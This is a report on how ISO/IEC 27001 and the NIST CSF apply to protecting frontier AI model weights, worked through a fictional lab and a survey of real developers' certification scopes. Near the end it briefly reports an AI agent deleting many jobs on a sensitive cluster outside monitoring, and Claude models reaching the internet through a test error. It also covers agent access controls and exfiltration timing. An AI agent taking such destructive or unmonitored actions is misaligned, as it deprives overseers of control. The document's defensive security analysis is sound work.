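### The CSF as a baseline for AI developers

Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, go further than the 2023 survey and recommend the CSF for a specific purpose. Their guidance is a profile of a different NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI risks in general. It is mainly for developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses.

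Barrett and colleagues recommend that these developers implement the CSF or an approximate equivalent to protect the confidentiality and integrity of unreleased model weights. They also name two stricter sources of controls, SP 800-172 and NIST's baseline for high-impact systems, and cite more specific practices, such as giving access to weights only to people whose jobs require it.

These options differ greatly in how much security they demand. NIST wrote SP 800-172 for organisations that need to withstand sophisticated attacks by nation states. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes its requirements as aiming to make systems hard to penetrate, limit the damage from any breach, and keep the systems working through an attack. A developer that chose the CSF instead could set itself a much lower target. The Berkeley recommendation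 is useful because it applies the baseline to model weights, which a company could otherwise leave out of its Profile, but it does not specify how well the company should protect them.

### NIST's draft Profile for AI

Respondents to the 2023 survey wanted security standards "tailored to an AGI context". NIST has since begun two projects that adapt its general guidance to AI, although neither is specifically about labs trying to build AGI.

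The Cyber AI Profile is a Community Profile that NIST released as a preliminary draft (IR 8596) on 16 December 2025. Megas and colleagues prepared it using published research, expert advice, a workshop and three public working sessions. It has three focus areas: securing an organisation's AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

The draft gives each of the 106 outcomes a priority in each focus area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), and lists any considerations specific to AI and references to other guidance. Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. They caution that "foundational" does not mean low priority.

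The data security outcomes are the most relevant to model weights and training data. This is how the draft treats them under "Secure":

| Outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data in storage (PR.DS-01) | 1 | Tampering with data can spoil a model's training, but the remedies are still ordinary ones such as encryption and backups. |
| Protecting data in transit (PR.DS-02) | 3 | Standard security practices apply. |
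| Protecting data in use (PR.DS-10) | 1 | It is hard to control what an AI system reveals from the data it can reach. |
| Keeping backups (PR.DS-11) | 2 | Organisations should keep tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. |

Under PR.DS-10, Megas and colleagues also offer the rule of thumb that a model is as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. This makes sense for a hospital that trains a model on patient records, because the model might repeat them. It works badly for a frontier lab, because a model trained largely on public web pages would count as not very sensitive, even if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A lab that used this rule to decide how to protect its weights would protect them too little.

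This is probably because the draft is for any organisation that uses AI. Its examples under "Secure" include restaurants forecasting demand and insurers setting premiums. The audience also includes developers of AI systems, but few of the other readers have weights that a foreign government would want to steal, and a restaurant has more reason to worry about what its chatbot tells customers.

The Profile is still unfinished. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more online working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments", with no new draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The renamed project still covers ordinary AI systems, including those that businesses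 already use.

### A catalogue of controls for frontier AI

NIST's other project deals with controls rather than outcomes, and researchers had called for something like it before it began. In October 2023, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined what AI developers could borrow from cybersecurity. They liked frameworks such as the CSF because measures like clear responsibilities and staff training remain useful when threats change. But they thought these frameworks were too general for catastrophic risks, and advised developers to consider stricter standards as well.

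To remedy this, Ee and colleagues proposed a detailed catalogue of safety and security controls for frontier AI that would serve the same purpose as SP 800-53 does in cybersecurity. They argued that a shared list would let developers find measures they had missed and let outsiders compare developers. They hoped NIST would write the catalogue, but suggested an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum as an alternative.

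NIST has not published a complete catalogue of this kind, but it is working on part of one. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of "overlays", each of which selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the current page for the project, lists five proposed overlays, two for AI agents and one each for generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers. NIST names model weights and training data among the components that the overlays will address, so the developers' overlay could eventually give labs something more specific than PR.DS-01. NIST (2025) also considered linking its controls to draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which would bring in some of the safety measures that Ee and colleagues wanted.

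NIST has been slow to produce the overlays. It had planned to issue the first one for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. It started with predictive AI and released an annotated outline of that overlay in January 2026. As of early December 2026, the project page listed nothing more advanced. The overlays will be optional, and organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

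The most demanding set of controls comes from outside government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for labs that need to resist the most capable nation states, the highest of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation. Its acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Like NIST's project, the standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. It is a first draft and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and changes to chips, so it is not a full catalogue either. It also leaves out most of AI safety.

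The draft shows how much more specific than the CSF a standard for AI labs could be. One outcome in the CSF is that networks are protected from unauthorised access. Thiergart and colleagues would require a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that even a thief who defeated every other safeguard could not copy them out. An inspector could check for both. For now, though, the draft makes the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting its buildings.

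## How do the standards apply to training clusters and model weights?

ISO/IEC 27001 and the CSF never mention model weights, so each lab has to decide how the standards' general wording applies to them. Larkfield, a lab invented for this example, has 400 employees, including 120 researchers. It rents a training cluster from a cloud company, which leases space from a data-centre operator. Its best model has about a trillion weights, which at two bytes each make a 2-terabyte file. Larkfield wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and keeps a CSF Profile.

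### Drawing the scope

Larkfield's head of security drafts two scopes for the certificate. The wide one covers the research, training, storage and serving of its models, along with the rented cluster and the devices staff use to reach it. The narrow one covers only the online service that business customers use.

Even the narrow scope includes a copy of the weights, because the service needs one to answer requests. Auditors could examine who has access to that copy. But the research storage holds an identical copy that all 120 researchers can read, and a thief would target whichever was easier to steal.

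Under the narrow scope, the research department is in effect an outside supplier that delivers finished models to the service. Larkfield has to consider this dependency, so auditors might ask how the file gets from research into production and how staff check that nobody has altered it. They would have little reason to ask who could copy the file before it left research. Larkfield could also conform without running background checks on researchers, recording who opened the research copy or ever auditing the cluster.

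There are reasonable arguments for starting with the service: customers mostly ask about it, its systems change less often than research systems do, and each system added to the scope means more records to keep. The CSF allows the same choice, since a Profile can cover any part of an organisation. Larkfield chooses the wide scope, which makes the rest of the work much harder.

NIST has guidance that helps with describing the cluster. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, also known as SP 800-223, cover supercomputers and similar machines, including those that train AI models. They divide such a system into four zones:

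- **Access zone:** the machines through which people log in and transfer files. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- **Management zone:** the servers that administrators use to configure the system, schedule jobs and collect logs.
- **Computing zone:** the chips that do the work, and the fast networks between them.
- **Storage zone:** the large shared file systems. At Larkfield, these hold the training data and the weights.

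A second document, SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adapts NIST's security controls to these zones. NIST published a draft for comment (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) and then the final version in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Both versions start from NIST's moderate baseline and add advice to 60 controls. The final version lists safeguarding AI models among the reasons to secure HPC systems, but it is not specifically about AI labs. Most of its authors work at US national laboratories, universities and government agencies.

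### Who does what

Larkfield doesn't own the chips or the building, so it depends on two other companies for part of its security. A typical division of the work would look like this:

| Job | Larkfield | Cloud company | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, doors and cameras | checks the evidence | sets terms in its lease | does it |
| Repairing machines and destroying old disks | checks the evidence | does it | controls who enters |
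| Keeping other customers out of the cluster | tests it where possible | does it | no role |
| Accounts, permissions and encryption keys | does it | supplies tools | no role |
| Research software | does it | supplies the basic system | no role |
| Watching for intruders | watches its accounts and traffic | watches the hardware and its own administrators | watches the building |

Cloud companies call this arrangement shared responsibility. *Building a secure and compliant HPC environment on AWS* (2024), a summary of guidance for Amazon's customers, applies it to NIST's four zones and suggests tools for each, such as private networks and identity management for the access zone, and records of configuration changes for the management zone. Larkfield would still have to configure these tools correctly. If it accidentally gives every account permission to read the weights, the cloud company's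 systems will let every account read them.

Both suppliers have ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which Larkfield can use as evidence for the controls they run on its behalf. For example, Larkfield can include the control on physical entry in its Statement of Applicability and explain that the data-centre operator carries it out. Larkfield's auditors would then mainly check how Larkfield chose the operator and how it supervises the work.

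Before relying on a supplier's certificate, Larkfield has to check that its scope includes the building and service Larkfield will use. A cloud company might have certified its standard services but not a cluster it built for one customer. Larkfield should also ask for the supplier's Statement of Applicability or a more detailed audit report.

Larkfield cannot take over the certificate itself, or the judgements behind it. The cloud company may have accepted the risk that a foreign government bribes one of its technicians, because most of its customers have nothing a foreign government would bribe someone to steal. Larkfield does, so it has to assess that risk again. Larkfield also has no contract with the data-centre operator, so if it wants the operator to report break-ins within a day, it has to persuade the cloud company to put that in the lease.

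At least one lab has described the security it requires of its partners. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), which covers the security introduced for Claude Opus 4, says that third parties hosting the company's models must have controls equivalent to its own. These include code review by several people, separation from other systems, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. Such terms are hard to enforce evenly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's latest published assessment on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity.

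### Finding every copy

Annex A includes a control on keeping an inventory of information and other assets (5.9), and the CSF has a similar outcome for data (ID.AM-07). Larkfield's first inventory has one entry for the weights, "the 2-terabyte file". After a few weeks of asking researchers, the head of security has a longer list:

- the finished file on the research storage, and its backup;
- checkpoints, which are snapshots that the software saves during training so that a run can resume after a crash;
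- versions of the model that researchers have trained further for particular tasks;
- compressed versions, which store each weight with less precision;
- the copies that serve customers, at each data centre and in the memory of the chips there;
- leftovers, such as a copy that somebody made to track down a bug;
- the encryption keys, and the passwords and tokens that let people or software read any of these files.

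Checkpoints are easy to overlook. If Larkfield keeps one a day during a three-month training run, it will have about 90 by the end, and those from the last week will be nearly as good as the finished model. Each is several times the size of the final file because it includes extra numbers that the software needs to resume training, but a thief can discard those and keep only the weights.

Compressed versions of a model are easier to steal because they are smaller. Larkfield's model takes up half a terabyte at four bits per weight instead of sixteen, and it may work almost as well. If the lab restricts access to the original but treats the compressed version as an ordinary research file, the version that is easier to steal has weaker protection.

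A lab that sells its models through several cloud companies has copies of the model weights in each company's cloud. A February 2026 report by Anthropic lists its Claude Opus 4.6 model as available through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It also lists versions of Claude for national security customers, which run in Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work.

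An easy improvement is to delete any copies in the inventory that nobody needs, which Annex A also covers (control 8.10, information deletion). Research computing has often kept data instead. Guo and colleagues describe archives that keep data for decades, which is sensible for climate records but would give attackers decades to steal an old checkpoint.

### Scoring two thieves

Larkfield now assesses the risks by rating each event's likelihood over the next three years from 1 (below 1%) to 5 (above 50%), and its impact from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a threat to the company's survival or serious harm to the public). Multiplying the two gives a score of up to 25. Scores of 6 or less need no further action. The head of security can accept scores from 8 to 12. Scores of 15 or more go to the chief executive, who must either pay for more protection or accept the risk in writing and explain why.

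Larkfield considers two ways the weights could be stolen. First, an employee could use ordinary access to copy the file. All 120 researchers can read it, and nobody would notice if one of them sent it elsewhere, so the head of security rates the likelihood at 4. Second, a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. It might use software flaws that nobody else knows about, recruit an employee or break in through a supplier. The likelihood is also 4. Both risks have an impact of 5, so each scores 20.

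These numbers are mostly guesses, because there are hardly any public cases to base them on. Auditors can check that Larkfield applied its own scale consistently, but they can't check whether the true chance of a state stealing the weights is 20% or 60%.

The impact score depends on whose losses count. Larkfield includes harm to the public, such as criminals using the stolen model for cyberattacks. Another lab could follow the same process correctly but count only its own losses. It might conclude that it would survive the theft with fewer customers, score the impact 3 or 4, and end up with a much less alarming result.

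### Choosing the controls

Larkfield chooses eight measures to reduce the two risks. Each corresponds to at least one control in Annex A and one outcome in the CSF:

| What Larkfield does | Annex A control | CSF outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the list of people who can read the weights from 120 to 12, and reviews it monthly | 5.18 Access rights; 8.2 Privileged access rights | PR.AA-05, permissions |
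| Requires a second person to approve each use of that access | 5.3 Segregation of duties | PR.AA-05, permissions |
| Checks the backgrounds of those 12 people and of the cluster's administrators | 6.1 Screening | GV.RR-04, security in staffing |
| Encrypts the stored files and keeps the keys in a separate system | 8.24 Use of cryptography | PR.DS-01, stored data |
| Separates the cluster from the office network and the internet | 8.22 Segregation of networks | PR.IR-01, network access |
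| Limits how fast data can leave the cluster | 8.12 Data leakage prevention | PR.DS-01, PR.DS-02 and PR.DS-10, data in storage, in transit and in use |
| Records who opens the weights, and sends alerts about unusual activity | 8.15 Logging; 8.16 Monitoring activities | PR.PS-04, log records; DE.CM-03, staff activity |
| Writes security terms into the cloud contract and checks that the supplier keeps them | 5.19 to 5.23, on suppliers and cloud services | GV.SC-05 and GV.SC-07, supplier risks |

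Each of these controls is worded generally enough that different measures could satisfy it. Larkfield could have addressed data leakage prevention with a filter that stops staff emailing customer lists, and segregation of duties with a rule that nobody approves their own expenses. Both would be legitimate, but neither would protect the weights. Larkfield chooses specific measures based on its inventory and risk assessment, so mistakes there carry over into its choice of controls.

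Requiring a second person's approval is probably the most useful control against insiders. Anthropic describes a version in which any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs the second person's approval, and each request leaves a record for investigators.

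This measure is weaker against people who need the weights for their jobs, because they make legitimate requests all the time and colleagues get used to approving them. When Anthropic introduced these protections, it aimed to stop "basic" insiders, meaning employees who neither have nor can request access to systems that process weights. It counted employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, as "sophisticated" insiders and did not claim to be protected against them. At Larkfield, sophisticated insiders would include the administrators and the 12 people on the list. Cutting the list from 120 reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but it doesn't make the remaining 12 any easier to stop.

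Anthropic said in 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls, many of them standard practice at other security-conscious companies. Its August 2026 report lists ten, according to ai.rud.is. These include two-party approval, separate network segments, limits on which cloud storage may hold the weights, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Larkfield could match nearly all of them to Annex A. However, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't indicate which six, so readers can't tell where the controls have gaps. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor, who works in confidence, could ask about those gaps if the weights were in scope.

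### Limiting outgoing traffic

Model weights are slower to steal than most secrets because the files are so large. A thief can photograph a page of research notes in a second, but sending 2 terabytes over a network takes a while, and it takes longer if the lab limits the connection speed.

A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and each byte has 8 bits, so Larkfield's file contains 16 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries a billion bits every second and would need 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The same sum gives the other times:

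| Speed limit | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed version (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the file overnight. At 10 megabits per second, Larkfield would have more than two weeks to notice the copying, or a few days if the thief compressed the weights first. These times assume that the thief gets the whole connection. In practice, the cluster has other traffic to send, and a careful thief would use only part of the capacity to avoid standing out.

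The limit helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes, which would take 18.5 days. It also has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined. If Larkfield allows 10 megabits per second on each of 100 connections, a thief who uses all of them can copy at 1 gigabit per second and finish in 4.4 hours. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a drive, and 2 terabytes fits on one the size of a matchbox. To prevent that, Larkfield needs the data-centre operator's guards and the cloud company's rules on disks.

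When the lab finishes a model, it must copy the weights to the data centres that serve customers, and it can't wait 18 days for each copy. It therefore builds a separate fast route, which opens only for approved destinations and only after two people agree. A thief would try to use that route, so it needs closer monitoring than any other. Ordinary customer traffic is less of a problem, because answers are mostly text and take up little capacity.

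In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing traffic "preliminary" and considered them more unusual than its other controls. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had broken into much of its systems could hardly finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped it in another way, because it had to work out what data was leaving and why. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

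NIST's guidance for high-performance computing offers little help in preventing the theft of model weights. Scientists need to move huge datasets in and out of these systems, so operators try to make transfers faster. Guo and colleagues note that data-transfer machines often bypass the usual kind of firewall because it would slow them down. The 2025 draft of the overlay offers a compromise, in which security software inspects a copy of the traffic without interfering with the original. That could alert Larkfield to a theft, but it wouldn't block it unless another system cut the connection. The draft adds no advice to NIST's control on protecting a system's boundary, where a limit on outgoing traffic would most naturally belong. A lab with weights to protect would have to add that limit itself, though a university probably wouldn't need it.

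### Why clusters resist ordinary controls

Larkfield's list of controls looks reasonable, but most of them come from office computing, where a security program can take a few per cent of a laptop's processing power without bothering anyone. On a training cluster, losing the same share could cost millions of dollars. Guo and colleagues observe that users of these systems may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their work.

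For example, Larkfield can encrypt the weights in storage without much trouble, but thousands of chips exchange data constantly during training, and encrypting all of it may be too slow. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet and suggest using private networks instead. This is reasonable if the private network keeps intruders out, but nothing else would stop an intruder who gets in from reading the traffic.

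The chips also have to decrypt the weights before using them, so encryption in storage protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who controls a machine while the model is running. Some newer chips can hide a job's memory from the machine's administrators, which helps against a dishonest employee of the cloud company. It helps less against Larkfield's own researchers, who often have to look inside a running model to diagnose problems. Data can remain in a chip's memory after a job ends, so both NIST documents call for clearing the memory before the next user gets the chip.

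Shared storage makes Larkfield's list of 12 people a less reliable control. Every machine in the cluster can reach the same file system, and each machine's own software usually controls which files its user may open. Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker who connects their own machine can ignore those permissions and read everything. They add that, depending on the set-up, an administrator of one machine may be an administrator of all of them. The fast connections that let one machine read another's memory can also bypass protections in the operating system. A researcher who is not on the list but has administrator rights on a single machine might therefore be able to get the weights. Encrypting the files with keys that only the 12 people can use would prevent much of this access, and would keep out the storage administrators too.

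Researchers need a lot of freedom to do their jobs, which rules out some other common measures. One is allowlisting, in which a computer runs only approved programs. It works on office laptops, and Anthropic uses it on employees' devices. But researchers write and change their own programs every day, and according to the draft overlay, keeping a list of approved software may be impractical on systems that allow this. Making people log in again at regular intervals is also awkward, because it can interrupt long jobs. According to the draft, organisations often set the interval to infinity. Larkfield can be stricter with administrators, whose access is more dangerous and who have fewer long jobs to interrupt. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic requires its most powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour.

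Larkfield has good reason to depart from NIST's advice on logging. Clusters produce too many records to keep, so the draft overlay recommends giving priority to the management zone, then the access zone, with storage and computing last. This order helps catch someone who is trying to take over the system, but Larkfield's most valuable files are in the storage and computing zones, and a researcher who misuses legitimate access may do nothing unusual anywhere else. The lab can keep the volume manageable by recording each job that opens the weights, rather than each of the thousands of machines taking part in it.

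Software updates raise a similar problem. Suppose Larkfield's policy is to install important security updates within 30 days, and a training run lasts 90. Larkfield must interrupt the run, update machines in turn while others continue, or document an exception. Guo and colleagues recognise that long jobs may outlast the deadline and need special handling. If Larkfield records and explains the exception and gets the risk owner's approval, it can still conform to ISO/IEC 27001, although the flaw that the update fixes stays open for another two months.

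AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are a newer difficulty. Larkfield's researchers use them to launch experiments and fix failed jobs. An agent often runs under the account of the person who started it, so it can read whatever that person can, at any hour. The two standards cover part of this. The CSF has an outcome on managing the identities of services as well as people (PR.AA-01), and Annex A has a control on managing identities (5.16), but background checks have no obvious equivalent for an agent. Larkfield gives each agent its own account with limited rights. For two-person approval, it also counts an agent and the researcher who started it as one person, because otherwise a researcher could ask for the weights and have an agent approve the request.

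These precautions matter only if they cover every agent. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted many jobs on a highly sensitive cluster while outside the company's automated monitoring. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but monitoring still doesn't cover all use of its sensitive clusters. Networks can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models reached the internet because of a mistake in an outside company's test set-up.

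Someone used to auditing offices might miss most of these problems. The draft overlay recommends assessors who know high-performance systems, and Larkfield should ask its certification body for one.

### Scoring again and accepting the rest

With the controls in place, the head of security scores the two thefts again:

| Thief | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Impact | Score before | Score after |
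|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | 4 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| A foreign state | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

Far fewer employees can now read the weights, and one who tries to copy them needs a colleague's approval and has to go undetected for several days. The head of security wanted to lower the likelihood to 1, but a shared cluster offers too many ways around its permissions. A score of 10 is still low enough for them to accept.

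The same controls are less effective against a state, which could recruit one of the 12 people, find a flaw in the software that enforces the approvals, or go through the cloud company. The likelihood falls only to 3, which on Larkfield's scale means a 5% to 20% chance over three years. The impact stays at 5 because none of the controls makes a stolen model less harmful.

A risk that scores 15 goes to the chief executive. Larkfield could move the weights to a network with no outside connection, but this would take years and slow down research. It could also decide not to build such a capable model, or buy insurance, which would compensate Larkfield but do little for anyone harmed by the stolen model. The chief executive rejects all three options and signs a statement accepting the risk for a year, citing the cost. Larkfield's criteria allow this and the paperwork is in order, so the lab can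 get its certificate.

Suppose another lab has the same protection as Larkfield, but its rules forbid anyone to accept a risk score above 12. It has to reduce the risk further or stop the activity. If it does neither, auditors can record a nonconformity because it has broken its own rule. The lab could therefore fail an audit that Larkfield passes, even though its policy is more cautious. It could also solve the problem by raising its limit to 15, which ISO/IEC 27001 allows.

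Barrett and colleagues are firmer in their guidance, asking AI developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. They cite NIST's advice that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. Larkfield could adopt such a threshold within its ISMS, and auditors would then hold the lab to it.

A real lab, Anthropic, has publicly made a decision like Larkfield's. Its 2025 protections covered criminals, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by some states, but not attacks by states that specifically target the company. In August 2026 it still did not claim to stop the most capable state attackers, and said that no developer of frontier models currently could, according to ai.rud.is. ISO/IEC 27001 still requires a lab in this position to record the risk and have an owner accept it, as Larkfield did.

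The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a public roadmap of safety and security goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyses an earlier version from the same year, points out that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments" but says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* marks it as complete as of 2 April 2026 because the company had chosen two projects and begun work. If Larkfield made a similar goal one of its formal security objectives under ISO/IEC 27001, its auditors could ask about progress at their next visit.

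## Which AI developers are certified, and what do their certificates cover?

Larkfield included its research systems in the scope of its certificate. Of seven real developers, six report that they are certified to or comply with ISO/IEC 27001, but none has published a scope that includes research systems. The published scopes cover products for business customers, or the cloud services and infrastructure behind those products.

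The table shows developers' certification status in early December 2026, based on their web pages and on certificates. A company marked "No public evidence found" may still have a certificate that it keeps private.

| Developer | Name of the organisation | Edition | Published scope | Research or training systems named | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 2022 | the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu; a second list is longer | none found | July 2026 |
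| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | 2022 | no wording given; the company lists the certificate for its commercial products | no wording given | undated |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Google LLC | 2022 | separate certificates for Google Cloud, Ads, Firebase and infrastructure | none found | Cloud certificate valid to May 2027 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Corporation | 2022 | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services | none found | certificate valid to June 2026 |
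| Mistral | Mistral | not given | not given | not given | undated |
| Cohere | Cohere Inc | not given | not given | not given | undated |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | no public evidence found | | | | May 2026 |
| Amazon, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance, Tencent | not checked | | | | |

A full count would include the eight developers in the last row, some of which probably have certificates. Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses whose customers expect certification. Companies known mainly for their models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are harder to guess about.

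The missing scopes for Mistral and Cohere matter more than the missing editions, because accredited certificates to the 2013 edition expired in October 2025 and any that are still valid must be to the 2022 edition.

### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI has published two different accounts of what its certificate covers. The longer one is in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a grid updated on 28 July that sets eight enterprise products against three audit programmes. These are SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 27701:2019, a standard for managing personal data. Six products have a mark for all three:

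- ChatGPT Enterprise
- ChatGPT for Education
- ChatGPT for Healthcare
- ChatGPT for Teachers
- the API Platform, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models
- Codex, an assistant for coding and other work

The remaining two products, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence (a platform for running voice and chat agents), each have two of the three marks. Both probably have the ISO/IEC 27001 mark, because the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 extends that standard, and a product could hardly meet the extension without the original. If so, all eight products have the ISO/IEC 27001 mark.

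OpenAI announced its certificate on its *Trust Portal*. The announcement describes a management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists the same three services.

The difference could have several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have widened the scope after the first audit without updating the older wording. It may also regard the versions for teachers and hospitals as variants of products already in scope. Or the grid may use a looser test, since OpenAI defines a mark as "publicly supported or in scope", and a company could support a standard for a product that its certificate doesn't name. A hospital about to buy ChatGPT for Healthcare should therefore check the certificate, which OpenAI offers for public viewing on the portal. The portal also lists a Statement of Applicability.

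Which list is right matters little for the risk of weight theft, because neither includes a training cluster, research storage or the tools that OpenAI's researchers use. As under Larkfield's narrow scope, auditors could ask about the copy of the weights used to serve customers. But no product on either list includes checkpoints from unfinished training runs or models that OpenAI has decided not to release. Both lists also omit the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT.

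OpenAI has chosen a broader scope for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It describes its management system under that standard as covering its "consumer and business AI products and models". The standard isn't meant for checking how a company protects its models from theft, but the wording means that auditors have already looked at part of OpenAI's work on models. There is no obvious reason why an ISO/IEC 27001 scope couldn't name models as well.

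### What Anthropic's certificate probably covers

Anthropic lists ISO 27001:2022 on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. Consumer products, such as the free and Pro versions of Claude, have a separate page. The commercial page does not give the wording of the certificate's scope, but refers customers to the company's Trust Portal for copies of its compliance documents.

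The best clue to the scope comes from Texas's scheme for approving the cloud services that state bodies use. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) for Claude runs from April 2026 to April 2029 and describes two services, Claude for Enterprise and the Claude Developer Platform (the API). Both run in a "production environment" that auditors have assessed for SOC 2. The description's only mention of training is a statement that Anthropic does not train on customers' data, which for the API is the default setting.

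Anthropic's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate probably covers the systems that serve Claude to business customers, and not the clusters that train it. This is only an inference from an audit under a different scheme, which was limited to the production environment. A company has a good reason to keep the same scope for its next audit, because it can reuse most of the evidence. The scope stated on the certificate could easily turn out to be different.

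In a July 2026 summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic names ISO/IEC 42001 as an external certification but doesn't mention ISO/IEC 27001. For protecting model weights, it points to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. The company also says that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity.

This summary doesn't mention an ISO/IEC 27001 audit of how Anthropic protects its weights, though it would have been a natural place to report one. The omission isn't strong evidence that no such audit took place, because the summary covers topics from child safety to electricity prices and may have left out ISO/IEC 27001 as a matter for the sales team. Still, the omission suggests that Anthropic runs two programmes side by side, with certificates for customers and its own frameworks for the most dangerous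 risks.

According to the same summary, Anthropic also requires vendors that store its data or host its infrastructure to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold "recognized certifications". Anthropic does not specify which, but ISO/IEC 27001 would be an obvious candidate. A supplier's certificate may therefore cover the buildings and machines that Anthropic rents for training, even if Anthropic's own does not. As with Larkfield, the supplier's certificate wouldn't cover Anthropic's own decisions about access.

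A customer who obtains the certificate can check whether its scope mentions terms such as "research", "model training" or "model weights". Vaguer wording would be harder to interpret. Software companies often certify the "development" of a service, meaning writing and testing the product's code. At an AI lab, the same word may or may not include training the model, and the customer could find out only from the auditors' report or by asking the company.

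### When a parent company's certificate covers a research unit

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a company with many ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Google's certification body has divided its work by product, so these certificates do not necessarily cover DeepMind's research.

The certification body EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued a certificate for Google's infrastructure that covers only enterprise customers and selected production systems. That copy expired in May 2024. A document about hosting health data (EY CertifyPoint, 2025) refers to another certificate, for Google Cloud, which is valid until 14 May 2027. EY CertifyPoint also issued certificates for Google's advertising products (EY CertifyPoint, 2025) and for Firebase, a platform for building apps (EY CertifyPoint, 2024). Each certificate applies only to the assets, services and locations listed at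 the back and refers to a dated Statement of Applicability.

All these certificates name Google LLC, so the legal entity alone does not show that a certificate covers Google DeepMind. The scope also has to include the research unit's own work, meaning the systems it uses and the people who run them. Google could get a certificate for Google DeepMind as it did for Firebase, but it has not published one that names the unit's research.

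The existing certificates cover some of Google DeepMind's work, including its finished models. Google Cloud's list of services in the scope of its ISO certificates, as of 16 July 2026, includes Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and Generative AI on Vertex AI, which lets customers run AI models. Auditors therefore have reason to examine how Google runs these services, including the computers that hold the models.

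The certificates may also cover the machines that researchers use. Google Cloud (2024) says in its Statement of Applicability from spring 2024 that a central infrastructure group ultimately owns the production machines and allocates them to teams on request. If Google DeepMind trains its models on machines from the same pool, it benefits from the same locks, guards and procedures for destroying old disks, whether or not the certificates name it in their scope.

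The certificates are least likely to cover the weights of models that are still in research. The Statement of Applicability includes an entry for control 5.9, the inventory of information. Larkfield began with the weights when it applied this control. Google Cloud instead says that the primary information assets belong to its customers and users, and describes itself as a steward of them. That is normal for a cloud business, but Gemini's weights belong to Google. The word "primary" leaves room for other assets, so the inventory could still include the weights.

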